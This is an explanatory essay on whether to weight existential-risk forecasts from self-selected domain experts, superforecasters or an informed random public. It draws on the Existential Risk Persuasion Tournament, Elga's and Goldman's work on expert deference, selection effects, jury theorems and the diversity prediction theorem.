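# Expert deference or broad-population opinion: whose forecasts of existential risk to weight

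## Whose estimates are compared, and why they cannot yet be checked

Existential risk forecasting tries to estimate the probability of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, originally defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction is the obvious case. On Bostrom's account, an empire that nobody could ever overthrow might also count, but a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

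Specialists in existential risks tend to give higher probabilities of extinction than people with a proven general talent for forecasting. The specialists know more about the subject, but many took it up because it already worried them, which is a reason to doubt their average estimate. Anyone who must rely on someone else's estimate, such as an official setting a budget for pandemic defence, has to decide whose to use.

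Forecasters need a narrower definition than Bostrom's, because people would never agree on the date when humanity lost its potential. The Forecasting Research Institute used two events in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify even as a catastrophe, since the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades.

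Neither event covers a permanent tyranny, so estimates of extinction risk and existential risk are not interchangeable. The philosopher Toby Ord's much-cited estimate of 10% for AI by 2120 is for existential catastrophe in the broad sense. In a summary of the tournament's AI results written with the Institute, Hadshar warns against comparing Ord's estimate directly with the XPT figures.

### The groups

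A domain expert, or specialist, is someone who works on or publishes about a particular risk, such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. The label covers a wide range of people. Williams, who wrote up the XPT's results on biological risk, reports that only 14 of the tournament's 80 experts specialised in that risk, and that eight of those 14 were graduate students. The Institute found its experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams cautions that the biorisk group does not represent the wider field.

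These people know their subject, but they may not be skilled at assigning probabilities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, as far as they know, the AI researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting in general.

Superforecasters have the opposite profile. The term comes from a four-year forecasting contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won with a team of online volunteers and gave the name to the top 2% of their pool. The 89 superforecasters in the XPT either held that original title or had come top in later contests. They qualified on questions about the next year or so, such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break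 out in a given country. Whether the skill carries over to distant events is unknown, according to a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser cited in *Is it so much to ask*.

The Institute also questioned members of the public. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes them as people "we just found on the internet" in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

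### Informed and self-selected

In these groups, informed people are those who have studied the evidence and arguments about a risk, and self-selected people are those who belong because of a prior interest in the subject or an opinion about it. Most informed people are also self-selected, because few people read hundreds of pages about extinction without first thinking the topic worth their time.

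The link appears even within a single profession. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether studying AI safety made the other experts worried or they studied it because they were already worried.

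| | Chose the subject | Did not choose the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Specialists | Nearly empty |
| Not specially informed | The audience at a public talk on the risk | The ordinary public |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience in the lower left, people who came to an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. The median among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Who chose to attend may not explain the whole difference, because the wording differed a little and more than two years had passed. Still, the result is a reminder that people can give very high estimates without professional knowledge.

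Filling the upper right cell would require picking people without regard to their views or interest, then giving them the information the specialists have and time to absorb it. None of the XPT's three groups meets that description.

Superforecasters come closest, but they don't fit neatly into the table. Tetlock and Mellers chose them for their accuracy on other subjects, not their interest in extinction, and by the end of the tournament they had spent months on the arguments. But they did volunteer for the XPT. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, which would leave the remaining group somewhat more worried than superforecasters in general. He suspects the opposite bias among the experts, since the most alarmed may have felt they had better things to do than spend 50 hours forecasting.

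### What hangs on the choice

By Hadshar's figures, the median AI expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a roughly eightfold gap. Some decisions would be the same under either estimate, but others depend on which one is used.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) examined whether faster science is worth having if it also brings dangerous technologies. The annual risk of death he derived from the experts' forecasts was 18 times the superforecasters' figure, but this hardly mattered because both were too low to change the value of science much. But for the annual risk of extinction, the experts' figure was 143 times the superforecasters'. A reader who expects civilisation to flourish for centuries if it survives the near future could reasonably welcome faster science based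 on the superforecasters' figure and reject it based on the experts'.

Clancy had to take his probabilities from somebody, and most users of such numbers are in his position. Taking them is deference: adopting another person's or group's probability, in whole or in part, in place of one's own. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates the complete form with a local weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, so is his. In general, for any claim *A* about the weather,

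P(*A* | her probability for *A* is *x*) = *x*.

Partial deference combines a specialist's estimate with one's own. With a simple weighted average, someone who starts at 1% and gives three-quarters of the weight to a specialist's estimate of 5% ends at 4%.

### Why nobody can keep score

A weather forecaster can earn this trust day by day, because anyone can compare the probability she stated with whether it rained. The usual measure of her error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain on a wet day scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. Scores from hundreds of questions make it possible to tell skill from luck.

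Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not work for extinction, because if it happens, nobody will be left to do the scoring (or only a few thousand people, under the XPT's definition). The only result anyone can ever record is that extinction did not happen. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom 2006) notes that no existential disaster has ever occurred, since we are still here. Anyone alive to check for past human extinctions will always find none, whether the danger was small or large.

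A single "no" is also very weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.1%, another gives it 5%, and humanity survives. They gave survival probabilities of 99.9% and 95%, a ratio of about 1.05. An observer who began with even odds on which of them was right should therefore end at about 51 to 49 in favour of the lower forecast. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 60 independent questions of this type, all ending in "no". Extinction would favour the higher forecast by 50 to 1, but nobody would be left to compare the two.

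Earlier deadlines are even less useful for checking the forecasts. The XPT also asked about extinction from AI by 2030, for which Hadshar gives medians of 0.02% among AI experts and 0.0001% among superforecasters. Survival until then will favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.0002.

Some of the tournament's other questions have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 out of 172, on topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons, and the next batch is due in 2030. These 38 measure accuracy over two or three years, on events much more ordinary than human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting artificial general intelligence, meaning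 AI able to do most economically valuable work.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a long record of forecasts on ordinary questions could not stand in for the missing record on existential risk. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, even for events whose true chance is one in a million. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

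Much of that number comes from letting F and G answer different questions, so that luck on ordinary events outweighs the tiny difference between them. If both answered the same questions, then by a rough calculation the number needed falls to about a hundred thousand. That is still several hundred times the length of the XPT, so someone who habitually overstates very small risks can still have an excellent record.

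Underestimating a small probability is easier to catch. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster unsure of a tiny probability does best to report the high end of the plausible range.

A good derivation can make up for a missing track record. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk of rare large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. No comparable data exist for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and government. In the reply *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, still defends using probabilities, arguing that they let people track who is consistently right about AI progress. That is a good reason to collect them, but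 it does not solve the problem with F and G, because a person can be right about progress every year and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of a hundred.

Tetlock and his collaborators have proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes in detail. The organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, which gives feedback within days instead of decades. The hope is that a team that cannot collude with the other, and expects it to be thoughtful, will do best by working out the most accurate answer it can. The XPT used a version of this method for its questions beyond 2030. Because the method scores forecasts by agreement rather than by outcomes, if both teams share a mistaken assumption, the forecasters who share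 it too will score well. Karger and his co-authors advise treating such measures warily, as imperfect proxies.

People may also forecast differently when their forecasts can't be scored against real outcomes. In the XPT, the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this pattern is consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. It is also consistent with people sincerely expecting harm from AI to come late.

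### The question about groups

Since the scores cannot show whom to trust, readers have to rely on what they can observe about the groups, such as how each one formed. The way a group formed can make its average opinion a poor guide.

The selection effect is the difference between the specialists' average estimate and the average that randomly chosen people would give if they had the same information and years of study. It is zero if people enter the field for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they would judge the risk to be, such as a vacant post or a good supervisor, and positive if people already inclined to worry are more likely to enter. The randomly chosen group could also be wrong, so removing the selection effect does not guarantee a correct estimate.

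People who share a purpose can end up sharing beliefs too. In *Ingroup Deference*, Trammell observes this of effective altruism, a movement whose members aim to do the most good they can. In principle only that aim unites them, but they also have an unusual distribution of opinions on whether AI will kill everyone. Trammell doubts that members should generally defer to one another's judgment.

An unusual opinion is not necessarily mistaken, though. Some people read the evidence with an open mind, found it alarming and changed careers. They too joined the field because of what they believed, but they based that belief on evidence that could have alarmed an outsider just as much. Others were alarmed first and read the evidence afterwards. A survey of people now working in the field would record the same high estimates from both groups.

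## The case for deferring to people who have studied the risks

The best reason to defer to specialists is that they know about dangers most people have never heard of. Someone who estimates the risk of a pandemic from the history of pandemics will miss any cause that history doesn't contain. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger described a scenario in which a war between major powers prompts a crash AI programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the resulting systems raise the risk of a biological disaster. An outsider who has never thought of that chain of events has no opinion on how likely it is.

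In *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, Roussos (2020) regards regularly discussing things that novices didn't know about as almost part of what it means to be an expert. It also seems unwise for a novice to hold on to their initial opinion once a reliable expert has given one. Professionals defer to one another all the time. For example, experimenters who work with radioactive materials look up the half-lives instead of measuring them.

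Karger's version of the argument is that superforecasters showed their accuracy on ordinary geopolitical questions in ordinary times, but AI may be changing so fast that forecasting it takes close knowledge of subjects such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. In that case, only people at the frontier may understand where AI is heading. Karger presented this as a reason to trust the experts but did not side with them. He also warned that both groups could be wrong and that the truth need not lie between their estimates.

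This argument supports the claim that specialists know how a disaster could happen more strongly than the claim that they know how likely one is. A virologist may know exactly what would make a virus spread faster but have no special insight into how governments would respond, and an estimate of extinction risk depends on both.

### The expert principle

Elga's rule for the weather forecaster is the usual way to state complete deference to any expert: P(*A* | the expert's credence in *A* is *x*) = *x*, where a credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A reader who follows this rule and learns that a specialist puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% will also put it at 3%, whatever he thought before.

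The rule has the same form as the Principal Principle, which links rational credence to objective chance. For example, someone who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, argues against the view that some theories of chance cannot explain why that principle holds. Chance is in a sense the perfect expert, but temperament and career interests can affect a human specialist's forecasts, so deferring to a specialist needs more justification.

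*Reflection and Disagreement* splits what she has to prove into information and judgment. She must know everything relevant that the reader knows, and she must respond to it properly. A weather forecaster who is drunk fails on judgment. A sober one fails on information if the reader has been secretly seeding the clouds. In that case he should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding:

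P(*A* | the expert's credences are P′) = P′(*A* | *X*),

where *X* is whatever he knows and she doesn't.

Existential risk specialists are well informed, but their judgment is more doubtful. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. This makes a specialist's estimate less valuable, but it is still worth more than a layperson's because she has more information to reason from, even if she reasons no better.

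Roussos defends deferring even to experts whose probabilities don't match the actual frequencies. He argues that because we know these experts are imperfect but not in which way, we should still expect to do better by adopting their probabilities than by keeping our own. Critics who say the experts are self-selected challenge this defence directly, because they claim to know the direction of the error.

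There is also a limit to how surprising an expert's forecast can be before we stop trusting the expert. Elga would follow his weather forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Readers disagree about how high an estimate of existential risk has to be to discredit the forecaster in this way, and for some a 20% chance of extinction this century is high enough.

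*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the rule also fails for modest experts, who are less than certain that they are the right person to trust. When a reader supposes that someone is the expert, he is certain, under that supposition, that she is. A modest expert isn't certain of this herself, so he cannot adopt all her credences.

The usual repair is to adopt the credences the expert would have if she learned that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this allows a reader to defer to someone he knows to be wrong. In their example, the expert always gives 80% to the false one of two possibilities. Her credences differ between the two, so if she learned which credences are the expert's, she would know which possibility is true. Her corrected credences would then be perfectly accurate, so the repaired rule allows deferring to her, even though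 nobody would want her to place bets for them.

They propose that deferring to someone means preferring to base any decision on her opinions rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure. One can also defer to her on only a single subject, such as tomorrow's weather.

"Any decision" is a demanding standard. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in five chance that specialists will put a certain risk at 3%, and that otherwise they will put it close to zero. She suspects them of exaggerating, so a report of 3% would convince her of only 1%. Her own estimate before hearing from them is therefore about 0.2%. She should let the specialists decide on a precaution worth taking if the risk exceeds 0.5%, since they will take it when they should and she would never take it on her own estimate.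 She should keep the decision on a precaution worth taking only if the risk exceeds 2%, because they might take it when the risk is really 1%. Since she would not hand over every decision, she does not defer to them by the standard of Dorst and colleagues. Biased specialists would still improve some of her decisions, but it would be best for her to hear their figure and correct it herself.

### How the expert came to the subject

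The size of that correction depends on how people enter the field. Elga's view is that trust in an adviser should reflect the circumstances in which she formed her opinion. If a friend can't think straight in hot weather and the two of you disagree on a hot day, what counts is her reliability in the heat, not her reliability in general. The same reasoning applies to an expert's route into her subject. Call the route *S*. The reader now needs

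P(*A* | the expert's credence in *A* is *x*, and she entered by route *S*),

which equals *x* only if the route is no further guide to *A* once he knows her credence.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the evidence about a new technology is alarming in one case out of five. Catastrophe follows 30% of the time when the evidence is alarming, and never otherwise. Three in four people who study the technology have open minds and raise the alarm only when the evidence is alarming. The fourth is a worrier who always raises it. A randomly chosen person from this group will raise the alarm in 40% of cases, while catastrophe happens in 6%, so the chance of catastrophe given an alarm is 6/40, or 15%. If everyone who raises the alarm estimates the risk at 15%, readers can accept that figure without adjusting it.

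Now suppose that the subject attracts worriers, who make up three-quarters of its specialists. A random specialist will raise the alarm in 80% of cases. She still says 15%, but the right figure is 6/80, or 7.5%. If the field attracted only open-minded students, the right figure would be 30%.

To decide whether to adjust specialists' estimates up or down because they chose their subject, a reader needs to know whether the field has more than its share of people whom any evidence would have alarmed. Alarm throughout the field doesn't show that it does. If every alarmed student joined, including both worriers and open-minded people, a reader could still take a single specialist's estimate of 15% at face value, but the field's unanimity wouldn't be additional evidence of risk.

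A sceptic also cannot treat the high estimates themselves as proof of bias. Elga imagines two friends, equally good judges as far as either knows, who keep disagreeing about which horse won a race. If one assumed each time that the other had probably made the mistake, he would become convinced that he was the better judge without ever checking a result, which is absurd. The same reasoning applies to specialists who dismiss superforecasters merely because their estimates are low.

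Independent grounds for trust are hard to find, though, when the disputed question is connected to many others. In Elga's example, two friends who disagree about abortion also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of the terminally ill, so neither regards the other as an equally good judge. Extinction from AI similarly depends on how far AI will advance, whether people will be able to control it and how well governments cope with new dangers. A reader who thinks the specialists are wrong about all of these has little reason to defer to them about extinction.

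### Goldman's tests

Elga leaves open how to rate an adviser. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, addresses that problem for a novice facing two supposed experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises or judge how well they support her conclusion, but he can watch how she argues. If she rebuts her opponent's points and the opponent never rebuts hers, Goldman takes that as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, since skilled debaters give them too. On AI risk, the test may not show which side has more expertise. After a later project in which concerned and sceptical forecasters argued at length, Karger judged that each side largely understood the other's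 arguments.

Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Let *H* be the disputed claim. If experts X and Y both believe it, the strength of that evidence is

If X and Y both believe a hypothesis *H*, the likelihood ratio their beliefs provide for *H* is [P(X believes *H* | *H* true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* false)] × [P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* true) / P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* false)]. The first factor is how many times more likely X is to believe *H* if it is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes *H*.

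Suppose X is three times as likely to believe *H* if it is true as if it is false. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not *H* is true, Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the likelihood ratio in favor of *H* from 3 to 6.

Karger recalls that some experts in the XPT said they were basing their forecasts on Toby Ord's book. Their agreement with Ord is evidence only if they would have noticed if he were wrong. Agreement from AI researchers in general, whose median was 5% in 2023, probably adds more, since many of them presumably entered the field to build things rather than out of fear.

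Credentials show that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and accepts its basic facts. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that its holder knows virology, but little evidence of her skill at estimating the probability of extinction, which no university tests. If existential risk researchers issued their own credentials, these would partly certify agreement with the issuers. Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession's expertise was doubtful despite its many credentials.

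To show how interests can bias research, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries even more about a bias that a whole field shares, because asking more of its members won't expose it. A research community may, for instance, habitually overstate its evidence to attract funding. People who study existential risk for a living need others to think the risk is serious, while people who sell AI have a stake in the opposite conclusion. Superforecasters have less to gain either way, so judging forecasters by their interests favours them.

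Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence of which experts to trust. Few people today could say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. She can then vouch for her students and colleagues, so trust can spread through the field. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, so nobody can become the first verified expert who vouches for the others. Specialists can prove themselves on shorter-term questions, such as AI progress, but Karger found little connection between people's short-run forecasts and their beliefs about risk.

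### Replies to the charge of self-selection

Defenders of the specialists can accept that the field is self-selected and still deny that its estimates are inflated, since people may join because the arguments are good. In the example of the students, if open-minded people joined the field because the evidence alarmed them, it would deserve more trust than its members' own figure suggested. This kind of selection is common and harmless in other fields. Few people become seismologists without believing that earthquakes are dangerous, and people don't generally trust seismology less because of it.

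But seismologists can check their beliefs against records of earthquakes. Without such a check, members of almost any movement could say they joined because the arguments are good. Giving up a well-paid career to work on a risk shows that someone is sincere, not that they are right. Better evidence would come from people who started out sceptical or entered the field for unrelated reasons, and from the proportion of readers who studied the same arguments and chose not to join, whom a survey of the field would miss.

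Another reply is that selection gives readers a reason to look harder for counterarguments, but not to call the question unanswerable. Every popular claim has spread partly for reasons unrelated to its truth, and people still evaluate them. AI risk has had public critics for decades, so counterarguments aren't hard to find.

That is good advice for people who can judge what they find, but it returns a novice to the original difficulty. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts because novices have so little prospect of assessing the issue well themselves, compared with people who have years of training. The published objections may also be a poor sample of the possible ones, since people who find a case unconvincing at the start seldom write a detailed rebuttal.

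Some defenders report that reading the critics made them more confident. One example is Raemon, who commented on the LessWrong forum post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), which presents Trammell's argument about how a group can filter out its doubters. Raemon wrote that he had at first held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk because it was complicated and he could imagine clever people persuading him of something false. Over four years he read the critics, among them the economist Robin Hanson, and thought that "they didn't seem to even understand or address the main points". He has since found critics who do address them. Some changed his view of what might be best to do about AI, but none persuaded him that the danger is small.

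Raemon was in effect applying Goldman's test of arguments, and Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the claim it attacks. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely good criticism would be if the claim were false. Suppose a false claim had an 80% chance of attracting a strong published rebuttal and a true claim had no chance. Finding no such rebuttal would multiply the odds in the claim's favour by five. If able sceptics rarely bothered to write, and the chance for a false claim was only 10%, finding none would multiply the odds by about 1.1. Noosphere89 thinks selection effects are usually strong and hard to remove, which would put AI risk nearer the second case. The absence of a good rebuttal would mean much more if someone had picked able people without regard to their views and paid them to look for one.

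## The case for an informed group that did not select itself

An alternative to deferring to specialists is to ask what randomly chosen people would believe after hearing everything the specialists have heard. The two groups could disagree widely even if every specialist is honest, careful and well informed.

Suppose 100 ordinary people had to study a risk for several years, after which 20 of them would put the chance of extinction at 20% and the other 80 would put it at 1%. Their average would be 4.8%. Now suppose people study the risk only if they want to, and those who would end up at 20% are eight times as likely to want to as those who would end up at 1%. Two-thirds of the specialists would then put the chance at 20%, and the specialists' average would be 13.7%. The medians are even further apart, at 1% in the first group and 20% among the specialists.

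Noosphere89 quotes a passage in which Trammell considers a claim whose doubters usually stop listening early. Trammell predicts that if people chosen at random had to hear all the arguments, most would not be persuaded.

The random group could still be wrong, because the 20 people who ended up alarmed might have understood the evidence better than the other 80. The main reason to prefer the random group is that individual mistakes tend to cancel in an average, while a bias that a whole field shares does not.

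### What averaging can and cannot fix

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem is about a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter must have the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* must be greater than one half. The voters must also be independent, so that learning that one of them is right says nothing about the others. For an odd number of voters *n*,

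P(the majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. This probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still have heard the same witnesses and learned the same methods, so they tend to be right or wrong together. When the evidence is misleading, a bigger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

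The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic theorem that allows for this. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence about a risk points the wrong way in three cases out of ten and the right way in the rest, even an enormous group would be right only 70% of the time.

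Equal competence matters too. If two people who are each right 60% of the time join a specialist who is right 80% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 74% of the time. Matching the specialist's accuracy without her would take a majority vote of 17 of the less accurate people. That is a reason to inform the random group before counting its votes.

Existential risk estimates are numbers rather than votes, so a result about averages is more directly relevant. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

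crowd's squared error = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

For forecasts *s*₁ to *s*ₙ with average *c*, and a true value *θ*, this means

(*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *c*)².

Suppose three people put a risk at 1%, 3% and 8%, and the true figure is 2%. They are off by 1, 1 and 6 percentage points, so their squared errors are 1, 1 and 36, which average 12.67. Their average forecast is 4%. The three forecasts lie 3, 1 and 4 points from it, and the squares of those distances average 8.67. The average forecast is off by 2 points, so its squared error is 4, which equals 12.67 − 8.67.

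The equation holds for any numbers. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls it trivial and derives it from Pythagoras's theorem. Because the variance is never negative, the average forecast can't do worse than the forecasters do on average. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), using the average answer does better in expectation than picking one of the answers at random. The average can still do worse than most of the forecasters, as in the example, where two of the three were closer to the truth.

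Now suppose that all three forecasters share a habit that adds 5 points to their estimates, making them 6%, 8% and 13%. The variance is still 8.67, but the average squared error is now 57.67 and the crowd's squared error is 49. Averaging still reduces the squared error by 8.67, but it doesn't remove any of the 5 points that the forecasters all added.

Page also gives a formula for the squared error to expect from the average of *n* forecasters:

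*B*² + Var/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) Cov.

Here *B* is the forecasters' average bias, Var is the average variance of their individual forecasts, and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of forecasters, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. With a bias of 5 points, a variance of 9 and no covariance, the expected squared error is 34 for one forecaster, 26 for the average of nine, and 25.01 for the average of 900.

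Surveying more specialists won't help much if the way people enter the field inflates its estimates. A researcher would have to recruit people by another route. These recruits might have their own bias, such as a tendency to dismiss anything that has never happened before, but at least it would have a different cause.

Seeking out disagreement for its own sake would be a mistake. More diverse forecasts do not always give a better average, because changing the forecasts changes their average squared error as well as the variance subtracted from it. In Romaniega's example with two forecasters, diversity more than triples and the crowd's squared error becomes over forty times larger. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Page's work on Econlib (2008), also stresses that diversity helps only when the individuals are competent.

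### Modesty and the choice of experts

Averaging also helps support a philosophical position called epistemic modesty. In its strong form, people should give their own view no more weight than that of anyone equally able and informed, and less than that of anyone better placed. Suppose two equally good doctors examine the same scan, and one puts the chance of a tumour at 70% and the other at 30%. A patient who knew no medicine would settle on 50%. According to the modest view, both doctors should do the same, since neither has any more reason than the patient to think the other misread the scan.

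A reader who thinks existential risk researchers are biased therefore can't simply fall back on his own estimate. He needs someone better placed than they are, and he may not qualify.

Philosophy of religion raises the same difficulty. Most philosophers who specialise in it believe in God, and most other philosophers don't. The specialists have spent longer on the arguments, but many of them probably took up the subject because they already believed. Modesty alone doesn't settle which group to follow. It would help to know what philosophers in general would think after spending years on the philosophy of religion, and the question about existential risk is of the same kind.

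### Attempts to find out what an informed public would think

Political scientists have tried to answer such questions by using statistics to estimate people's "enlightened" or "fully informed" preferences. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, by the political scientist Scott Althaus, quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of these as the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would know if they could live out the consequences of each choice before making it. Nobody could have that information about extinction.

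Caplan describes the method in another post on Econlib (2008). Researchers first test people's political knowledge, for instance by asking how many senators each state has. They also ask for people's policy views and record characteristics such as income, gender and party. They then estimate how views vary with knowledge among people who are otherwise alike. Finally, they predict what each respondent would say if they had a top score and nothing else about them changed, and average the predictions.

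*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) used American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 to show that the public's limited and uneven knowledge could significantly distort measures of its opinion. In his post *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, Caplan says that Althaus's later book provides a mass of evidence that better-informed people want different policies, even after controlling for many other traits. But he also reports that Robert Erikson, another political scientist, was unconvinced.

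This method has a problem when applied to existential risk, because people choose what to learn about. Suppose that a tenth of the public knows a lot about AI risk and puts the chance of extinction at 10%, while everyone else puts it at 1%. If the two groups are alike in income, party and the other recorded traits, the method will predict that a fully informed public would say 10%. But perhaps the knowledgeable people believed 10% before they read anything, and the reading would change nobody's mind. A fully informed public would then average 1.9%, the same as the public's current average. Controlling for age and income doesn't help if the groups differ in how readily they worry.

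Caplan used a similar approach to compare economists with the American public, and large differences in their beliefs remained after he controlled for many other characteristics. That makes it less likely that economists think differently merely because they are richer or have different politics. But people who already think like economists may be more likely to study economics.

A better method is to inform people and measure how their opinions change. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to do this. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to an event, often a weekend long. Participants receive briefing materials meant to be balanced, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the survey again. By comparing the two surveys, the organisers can separate the effect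 of the event from the opinions people brought to it.

Some self-selection remains, because people can turn down the invitation. Comparing the participants' first answers with those of people who declined shows whether the participants started with unusual opinions, but not whether they are unusually easy to persuade.

Citizens' assemblies also bring together ordinary people, but usually to agree on recommendations. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites assemblies on climate change that called for widespread changes in policy and for laws against ecocide. It also reports that people often become more concerned and more willing to act once they deliberate about a subject, so a group that did not select itself may not be calmer than the specialists. However, an assembly's recommendations don't show how likely its members think a catastrophe is, because people can support drastic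 action either because they think one is likely or because they think even a small chance of one is intolerable.

To estimate existential risk with such a group, organisers would have to ask each participant privately for a probability before and after informing them. Experimenters run a much shorter version when they show people arguments about AI and ask for their estimates again.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

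Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field of existential risk research is too small and too uniform to be left to judge these risks alone. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, much of its money comes from billionaires and millionaires, and analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. They call it decidedly elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members would be unlikely to come up in a random draw from the population.

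Their remedy is to bring more kinds of thinkers into the field and put its policy proposals before citizens' assemblies and the wider public. They argue partly that this would make judgments more accurate and partly that everyone has a stake in the decision, two claims that need different evidence.

Cremer and Kemp base their argument about accuracy on a theorem by Page and the economist Lu Hong, which Landemore uses to argue for democracy. According to the theorem, a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual solvers under certain conditions. Cremer and Kemp conclude that increasing diversity helps more than making individuals more accurate, and that a more varied field would probably be better at predicting how humanity might die out.

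The theorem doesn't support that much. In Romaniega's account, it assumes that all the solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, that none of them ever makes a solution worse, and that someone can improve on any solution short of the best. It follows almost immediately that a group with enough different members will reach the best solution. Forecasting extinction is different because if one person proposes 5% and another proposes 1%, the group can't tell which answer is better.

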